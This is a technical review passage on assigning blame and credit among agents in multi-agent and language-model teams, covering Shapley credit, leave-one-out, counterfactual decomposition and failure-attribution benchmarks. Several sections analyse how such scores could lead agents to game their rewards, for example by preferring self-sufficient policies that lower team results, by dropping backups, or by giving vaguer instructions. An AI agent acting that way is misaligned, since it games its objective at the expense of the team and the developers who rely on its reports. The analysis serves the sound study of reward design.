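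The robot tries only one corridor per day, so a log of its choices and results looks the same in all three cases. The robot's responsibility for today's failure could be anything from 0 to 1.

Researchers resolve this by assuming a particular type of causal model. The papers from 2022 and 2023 use Gumbel-Max models, which predict a different outcome only if the change in actions made that outcome relatively more likely. In the corridor example, both choices have the same odds, so such a model implies that the robot would have been stuck either way. That conclusion comes from the assumed model and can't be confirmed from the log.

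Blame for expected performance avoids the problem because the return depends only on probabilities, but it requires knowing the agents' policies, which evaluators may not know. The problem only partly affects the average version of responsibility. The unknown relation between the corridors changes the robot's average blame, but not how much the robot can reduce that blame by choosing a better policy.

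### Following an effect through the team

An evaluator may also want to know how a different action would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of one action into a part that passes through the agents' later decisions and a part that passes through the environment.

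In the paper's main example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment later fails. With vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success.

To isolate the agents' part, the researchers let the clinician and the AI make the later decisions they would have made after the vasopressors, but have the patient's condition respond as if the original treatment had been given at step 10. The agents' part accounts for 0.374 of the 0.82. The other 0.446 is the environment's part, the amount lost in going from the full alternative scenario to this mixed one.

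The environment's part could instead be measured by changing the treatment while holding everyone's later actions fixed. The two parts may not then add up to the total, because the value of a later decision can depend on the patient's condition. A gridworld experiment confirmed this.

They use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI, again relying on Young's theorem. In tests on 600 failed treatments, they selected 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the total differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley scores always added up to it. The clinician's share shrank as the clinician accepted the AI's recommendations more often.

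The environment's part is divided separately among the states over time, according to how much knowing the chance events at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, almost all of the environment's part fell on the patient's state at step 13, three steps after the decision.

The researchers suggest using these results to adjust blame for what an agent could have foreseen. An evaluator might expect the clinician to know how a drug affects a patient but not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond to the change. Leaving out the AI's responses would reduce the clinician's blame to 73.5% of the total. This seems fair for a clinician who had no chance to learn, but it would give others a reason to stay ignorant of how their colleagues behave. The evaluator could avoid that by asking what the clinician should have known.

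Triantafyllou and colleagues don't test performance monotonicity in their main experiments. The property doesn't apply directly because their scores explain the effect of one alternative action instead of rating a whole policy. Testing it would require a rule for turning these scores into blame for each policy an agent could choose.

The method also assumes that the causal model satisfies noise monotonicity, which limits how the same noise can affect different outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that real systems often violate such assumptions. They suggest reporting bounds on each score instead, although the scores might then no longer add up to the total.

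### When responsibility enters an agent's objective

Mu and Najib describe their 2026 measure as backward-looking. An agent bears responsibility if it belongs to a group whose strategies guarantee the bad outcome and the other members' strategies alone would not. The degree of responsibility, however, is the agent's Shapley share of how much the agents could have lowered the probability of that outcome. This share depends on the agents' strategies, not on what happened in a particular run, so in practice it works like blame for expected performance.

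Their definition violates performance monotonicity, which they don't test. In the two-agent game, with rewards halved as before, switching from 0 to 1 raises agent 1's degree from 0.5 to 0.55 even though the switch makes failure less likely.

One of their monotonicity claims also fails. They state that an agent's responsibility never falls when the bad outcome is defined more broadly, provided the agents could have avoided it. Suppose both agents slack. For the outcome "both agents slack", each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. For the broader outcome "agent 2 slacks", agent 1's degree is 0, because agent 2 brings it about alone.

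To weigh reward against responsibility, the agents subtract λ times their degree of responsibility from their expected reward. For goals that involve reaching or avoiding certain states, the memory needed to find a Nash equilibrium grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Their worked example again uses the two cars on the snowy road, with λ = 10. They report an equilibrium in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625. These figures are unreliable because the calculation gives the first car zero responsibility regardless of what it does, while under their definition its degree of responsibility is 0.64 when neither car brakes.

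Applying the definition consistently gives a different result. The first car earns 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, and loses 3 in a crash. The second earns 1 for braking and 3 for not braking, and loses 1 in a crash. The first car then always prefers to brake. When it does, the second car earns 2 less by braking but lowers the probability of a crash by only 0.08, from 0.2 to 0.12, so it doesn't brake unless λ is above 24. At λ = 10, the cars behave as they would if they didn't care about responsibility.

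The pallet example shows that an engineer who responds to poor results by increasing λ can strengthen a bad incentive. We can divide the example's returns by 14 to turn them into probabilities of success, and let each robot earn 1 for a success. If robot 2 stays parked, carrying boxes gives robot 1 an expected reward of 6/14 and a responsibility of 4/14. Waiting gives it no reward and a responsibility of 3/14. When λ is above 6, robot 1 therefore abandons the boxes.

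### Blaming breaches of rules

All these measures assign blame based on what would have changed the outcome. An evaluator could instead blame agents for breaking rules. In the crossing example from Triantafyllou and colleagues' blame attribution paper, this would put the blame on the driver who ignored a stop sign rather than the one who would probably have avoided the crash by speeding.

Tracing the causes doesn't shift the blame in this way. The driver who obeyed the law has a degree of 1 because they could probably have prevented the crash on their own. The driver who ignored the sign could not have, so they have a degree of 0.

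Rules have practical advantages as incentives. An agent's score depends on its own conduct, so it can't gain by relying on an ideal partner. Luck matters less, because running a stop sign is a breach whether or not anyone crashes. The evaluator doesn't need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A rule that robot 1 must carry boxes unless robot 2 is at the pallet would remove robot 1's reason to wait.

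But rule-based blame lacks both performance monotonicity and invariance. The second driver would have achieved a better outcome by speeding but received more blame, and the first driver is blamed even though it could not have prevented the crash. An agent that wants to avoid blame also has no reason to do more than the rules require, and in a new situation the rules may require the wrong thing.

A compromise is to ask which permitted alternatives would have changed the outcome. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock developed a related idea, in which an evaluator ranks alternative scenarios by how normal they are and can disregard abnormal ones. If speeding is not a permitted alternative, the second driver is no longer responsible for the crash. The first driver isn't responsible either, because stopping at the sign would not have prevented it. The evaluator would need a separate penalty for ignoring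 the sign, and could apply it on every trip, including the many without a crash.

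## Do these failures carry over to teams of language-model agents?

To compute a coalition shortfall, an evaluator must find the best that a group of agents could have done. A planning algorithm can do this for a board with 64 cells, but it can't search through every message a language-model agent might have written. Researchers who score such agents therefore usually ask the easier question of how the team would have done without some of its members.

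Credit computed by removing agents measures what the remaining agents produced, not what any agent could have repaired. In the pallet example, robot 1 carries boxes worth 6 while robot 2 stays parked. Removing robot 2 changes nothing, so it gets a credit of 0, the same as a robot that could never have helped. But its Shapley blame was 4, because it could have come to the pallet.

Robot 1 also loses its reason to wait by the pallet. It gets no more help from a missing partner than from a parked one, so its credit is 6 for carrying boxes and 0 for waiting. Removing agents eliminates the best-response version's bad incentive in this example but creates another one.

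### Scoring agents by taking them away

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to turn one score for a whole team into training signals for its members. In their running example, a planner suggests how to analyse some data, a database agent writes queries and an analyst interprets the results. An evaluator gives the final answer a score from 0 to 1. The value of a coalition S is

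v(S) = the score when only the agents in S work normally

The absent agents follow a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing or acting like a frozen reference model. To estimate v(S), a program replays the original conversation up to the first turn of an absent agent, and the remaining agents write new messages from there. Three agents have eight possible coalitions. For larger teams, the program can sample joining orders instead of running every coalition.

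Agent i's credit is its Shapley value, which uses the same weights as Shapley blame but takes v(S∪{i}) − v(S) as the agent's marginal contribution to S. Yang and colleagues divide each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which can be another language model, labels each message +1, 0 or −1 according to whether it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution. A message's share of the credit is 1/k + λ·(its label − the agent's average label), where k is the number of messages and λ sets how much the labels matter. If an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1, and λ is 0.25, the messages receive 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05.

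Yang and colleagues say the agents' credits add up to the team's score, but this is true only if a team made up entirely of baselines would score 0. If a team of only frozen reference models would score 0.6 and the real team scores 0.8, the credits add up to 0.2. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later work.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) uses a similar calculation to explain a team's behaviour to people. It estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and the agents left out of a coalition act at random. Weinberg tested it on four small environments with two or three agents, such as a grid to cross and traffic lights to coordinate. The agents followed simple greedy policies and were not language models.

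Analysing all 90 episodes took 3.18 seconds on an ordinary processor. In the grid task, the more skilled agent received a credit of 5.33 and the other received 4.87. The traffic results are harder to rely on because the results table gives all three agents negative credit, while the discussion describes their credit as positive. The tests show that the calculation takes little computing time for tiny teams, but they provide little evidence about its accuracy for agents that hold long conversations.

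### Why an agent may prefer a worse team result

When absent agents are removed, agent i's policy affects v(S∪{i}), where it is present, but not v(S), where it is missing. An agent that wants as much Shapley credit as possible must therefore maximise

Σ w_S · v(S∪{i})

This is a weighted average of results for teams that include agent i but lack a random set of its teammates. The full team has a weight of 1/n, the same as agent i working alone, and on average half of agent i's teammates are missing. Here an agent has a reason to act as if some of its teammates were absent, whereas with best-response coalitions it had a reason to act as if they were better than they are.

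Suppose agent 2 produces nothing by itself. Agent 1 can write a detailed plan, which is worth 0 alone and 10 once agent 2 carries it out. Agent 1 can also do a rough version of the whole task, which is worth 6 alone and 7 once agent 2 tidies it up.

| Agent 1's policy | Result alone | Result with agent 2 | Shapley credit of agent 1 | Shapley credit of agent 2 | Leave-one-out credit of agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
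| Write a plan (complementary) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Do the whole task (self-sufficient) | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 7 |

Agent 1's Shapley credit is the average of its results with and without its partner. It gains 1.5 in credit by choosing the policy that lowers the team's result by 3. Leave-one-out credit, which is the full team's result minus the result without the agent, gives the right incentive for the same reason as difference rewards. But when agent 1 writes a plan, the two agents' leave-one-out credits add up to 20, which is twice what the team produced, so they can't serve as shares of a payment.

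The conflict can grow with the team. If ten agents score 1 together but nothing when any of them is missing, each gets a Shapley credit of 0.1. If one agent switched to a policy that scores 0.2 with or without the others, it would double its own credit but cut the team's score by 80%.

Yang and colleagues argue that sabotage can't increase an agent's share because it shrinks the total to be divided. They are right about a policy that lowers the result for every set of teammates, since this also lowers the agent's credit. But a policy that harms the full team and helps smaller ones can raise the agent's credit. In the two-agent example, the total falls from 10 to 7 while agent 1's share rises from 50% to 93%. They also claim that duplicating a colleague's work earns almost no credit. That is true of leave-one-out credit, but if two agents can each do the whole job alone, each gets a Shapley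 credit of half the job's value.

No other formula can avoid the problem if its credits add up to the team's result and it gives nothing to agents who add nothing. The argument that ruled out such a formula for blame also applies to credit. Suppose two agents produce 10 together and nothing apart, and either could switch to a policy that produces 7 with or without the other. If one switched, it would receive all 7, because the other would then add nothing, even though the team's result had fallen from 10 to 7. Performance monotonicity therefore requires that each agent receive at least 7 under the original policies, but there is only 10 to divide.

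The worked numbers for best-response blame therefore don't carry over to these systems, but the conflict between efficiency, invariance and performance monotonicity does.

The choice of baseline affects how strong the bad incentive is. Suppose a stand-in replaces agent 2 when it is absent, and agent 1's self-sufficient policy still earns 6 with the stand-in. If the stand-in can turn agent 1's plan into a result worth more than 3, agent 1 prefers to write the plan. A frozen copy of the real agent 2 would eliminate the distortion as long as agent 2 stayed the same, but agent 2's own credit would then measure only how much it had changed since the copy was made.

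A developer might want agents that can cope with missing teammates, for instance if some services often go offline. Shapley weights would suit a team in which every number of absent teammates is equally likely, but few developers would accept a team that unreliable. If the agents almost always respond, the full team's result should get far more than the 1/n of the weight that Shapley gives it.

### Training with one agent left out

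The best experimental results come from SHARP, a training method presented in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026). Its name refers to Shapley, but it assigns credit to workers by leave-one-out. SHARP trains a planner to divide a question into subtasks and workers to solve them using search and other tools. One language model plays all the roles, with different instructions for each.

After a run, the program masks one worker's contribution and checks whether the final answer is still correct. A team's value is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the worker's credit is 1 if the answer is correct only with the contribution, −1 if it is correct only without it, and 0 otherwise. In one run, the planner asked a worker what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The planner gave the correct figure of 92% using the worker's search results but answered 85% from memory when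 they were masked, so the worker's credit was 1. If the planner had remembered the correct figure, the worker's credit for the same search would have been 0.

Each agent's reward combines the correctness of the answer (weighted 0.9), the agent's own credit (0.9) and a score for valid use of tools (0.1). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions that require several linked facts. They then tested it on held-out questions of the same kind and on three other benchmarks.

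| Method, all with Qwen3-8B | Linked-fact questions (MuSiQue) | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, no training | 38.23 | 26.34 |
| Single agent, trained | 45.93 | 27.89 |
| Best earlier multi-agent method (MATPO) | 47.00 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline gains of 23.66% and 14.05% are relative improvements over the average single-agent and multi-agent baselines. The average gain over the best baseline is 1.75 points. On the linked-fact test, crediting only the planner led to a score of 47.60 and crediting only the workers led to 48.00, so most of the gain came from crediting both. That test has 200 questions, so the 3.76-point difference from MATPO is seven or eight questions.

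Computing the credits nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens (word fragments) per question instead of 9,100. SHARP reduced the share of worker calls that harmed the answer from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share that helped from 11.03% to 12.96%. More than 80% of calls did not affect whether the answer was correct.

A worker's leave-one-out credit doesn't reward it for becoming self-sufficient at the team's expense, but the planner's credit can reward the planner for having no backup. The planner's credit is λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as 0. Suppose each worker finds a necessary fact with probability 0.7, independently of the others. With one worker, the team answers correctly 70% of the time and the worker's average credit is 0.7. If the planner gives the same subtask to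 two workers, accuracy rises to 91%, but each worker's average credit drops to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 because each is needed only when the other fails.

With two workers, the planner gains 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.189 from better accuracy and loses 0.9 × λ × 0.49 = 0.441λ in credit. If λ is above about 0.43, it earns more by using a single worker. The reduced use of text after training could reflect less waste, as the researchers suggest, or fewer backups. Overall accuracy improved in their tests, so any harm from fewer backups did not outweigh the benefits.

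### Payments that agents negotiate

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses credit to persuade self-interested agents to cooperate in the first place. In its simplest game, two agents are locked in a room. One can pull a lever, which reduces its own reward by 1 and lets the other leave and collect 10, so neither has an incentive to pull it. A coalition's value is the total reward its members would earn. The pair earns 9 and the agents are equally necessary, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5. The agent that escapes must therefore transfer 5.5 to the other.

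The agents estimate this payment without running every coalition. Before acting, each agent prompts its language model to judge how its planned action would affect the others, then asks for compensation if it would help them or offers it if it would harm them. Afterwards, each agent estimates its contribution from the record of the task, and the agents negotiate the final division. They state their intentions, propose transfers, and accept, reject or counter offers in a fixed format.

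The formula for the final estimate uses the agent's marginal contribution to the full team for every coalition. Since the Shapley weights add up to 1, the result is again leave-one-out credit. In the locked room, where neither agent can earn anything without the other, it would give each of them 9. Together they would claim 18 when there is only 9 to divide, so the negotiation has to settle the difference.

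Hua and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the locked room, agents failed consistently when they couldn't negotiate, and with ordinary negotiation they cooperated only some of the time. Adding the judgement made before acting led them to cooperate, but the division was often unfair and favoured the first agent to reach an agreement. With the full method, payments came close to the fair ones.

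The second game has four heroes who must defeat a monster within ten turns. Attacking earns a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earns 0.5. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes preferred to attack and neglected to protect each other. They shared the task of drawing attention and performed better with the full method. The rewards for the main protectors and healers were about 4% to 6% too low without the final estimate of contributions.

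The third test used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as programmer and chief technology officer. For two small programs, Hua and colleagues compared each role's share of the reward with a range calculated from its lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Seven of the 12 shares fell within the range. The largest error was on a body-mass calculator, where the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward and the top of the range was 11.7%.

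This comparison is a weak test of Shapley credit, because counting an agent's output doesn't show what the team would have produced without it. At one point, the paper also describes the rewards as assigned by humans, so it is unclear how far the test evaluates the agents' own agreements.

The payments solve an incentive problem in the locked room, where an agent would otherwise lose by helping. But an agent paid its exact Shapley value could have a reason to find its own exit. If it could earn 5 alone and left its partner with nothing to add, its credit would rise from 4.5 to 5 while the total fell from 9 to 5.

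The experiments in these papers don't test for this distortion. The agents in *MACIE* have fixed policies, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* compares leave-one-out credit with no individual credit, not with a full Shapley average. In the locked room, an agent has no way to succeed alone. The incentive follows from the formula, but these results don't show how strongly a language-model agent would respond to it.

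### Finding the responsible agent in a log

If a team fails completely, its score is 0, which leaves nothing positive to divide as credit. For failures, Yang and colleagues therefore look instead for the first message that put the run on course to fail, then train the agent to prefer a better one. This requires a reliable way to find that message.

Other developers also need to diagnose failures. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-agent systems, describes diagnosis as a precondition for systems that reorganise themselves after failures. A misunderstood instruction or an invented fact can pass through several agents before anyone notices, and the agent that produces the wrong answer may only have relied on another agent's output.

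In the benchmark of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, methods must identify a single decisive error, meaning an agent and a step such that correcting the step would have saved the run. The best method of 2025 identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports step-level accuracy 3.45 percentage points above the previous best for hand-designed teams and 4.40 points above it for automatically generated teams, as well as the best agent-level accuracy for hand-designed teams. The whole benchmark contains 184 logs, so each step-level gain amounts to about eight logs at most.

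The method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back to the earlier messages that supplied the information used there. It then follows the errors forward to separate agents that introduced a mistake from those that only passed it on. A second search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches produce at most four suspects, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

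That last judgement is a prediction, because the program doesn't rerun the task with the step corrected. The human labels are judgements too. When more than one correction seems able to make the run succeed, the method also applies fixed rules for assigning responsibility, for example between the author of a plan and the agent that carried it out. Its accuracy therefore depends partly on whether these rules match the annotators' conventions.

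More than one step, or none, can meet the definition of a decisive error. If correcting either of two steps would have saved the run, both qualify, and the benchmark's convention is to use the earlier one. If two mistakes would each have ruined the run alone, neither qualifies, because correcting only one wouldn't have saved it. None of the three idle robots would have made a decisive error, because no single robot could have lifted the crate.

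### How often experts disagree

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree about which steps caused a failure. They collected 289 logs from 121 team designs and recruited three specialists with at least five years of experience in AI. Each specialist examined every log independently, which took about 115 hours per person. For each step, the specialists recorded whether it had contributed to the failure, why, and what the agent should have done.

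Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, only 16.2% were flagged by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. So if one expert flagged a step, there is only about a 48% chance that another expert, chosen at random, flagged it too.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. An expert who thinks the team should have searched the web first will blame the step where it started writing code instead. Another may accept that plan and blame a later error in the code. Each has a different successful run in mind, so reading more carefully won't necessarily make them agree.

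In and colleagues also asked language models to find the faulty steps. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it chose them, and compared these rankings with the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Teams designed by hand | Teams generated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best single model | 0.44 | 0.79 |
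| Best combination of different models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The higher scores in the second column partly reflect shorter logs, which averaged eight steps instead of 33. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. The results suggest that models can find steps that experts consider faulty. But the new benchmark changes both the logs and the scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier failure came from accepting only one answer. These rankings also can't be compared directly with the percentages for identifying a single agent or step.

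### From a disputed label to a penalty

In and colleagues suggest using the rankings for debugging, starting with the steps that everyone flags. This is a good use for uncertain labels, since a wrong guess wastes some of a developer's time. Using the labels to set training rewards or penalties changes how agents behave, so the developer also needs to know how often the labels are wrong and in which direction.

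Random errors mainly weaken the signal. Suppose a method imposes a fine of 1 on one agent after each failure in a team of four. It picks the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. On average, the agent at fault is fined 0.535 and each of the others 0.155. Being at fault therefore raises an agent's expected fine by 0.38, whereas it would raise it by 1 if the method were always right. A developer who knows these rates can adjust for them.

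Errors are more harmful when they follow a pattern. If the method picks the planner every time it is wrong, the planner's expected penalty for a failure that someone else caused is 0.465, almost as much as the 0.535 for its own. The convention of blaming the earliest decisive error biases blame toward planners, because they usually act first. The planner might learn to give vaguer instructions that are harder to fault, even if they make the team's work worse.

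A developer should therefore report the uncertainty along with the score. A study by In and colleagues found that different models disagreed with each other considerably more than repeated runs of one model did, so running the same model ten times would make its label look more certain than it is. Agreement between several models or experts is a better guide to how certain the label is, although they can still share a mistake.

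Even then, an agent's share of the votes doesn't measure its share of responsibility. If two experts blame the planner and one blames the programmer, the planner hasn't necessarily caused two thirds of the failure, because each expert may think the agent they named was entirely at fault. A developer could use the votes to give disputed examples less weight in training, but charging the two companies two thirds and one third of the loss would need a separate justification.

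Blackstone consistency would require an evaluator to assign each agent the least blame that any plausible attribution supports. In this example, neither agent would receive any blame, because each is considered innocent by at least one expert. In the logs of In and colleagues, a rule that penalises only the steps every expert flags would ignore about 84% of the steps that at least one expert thought were faulty. It would also give agents a reason to fail in ways that experts find hard to agree on.
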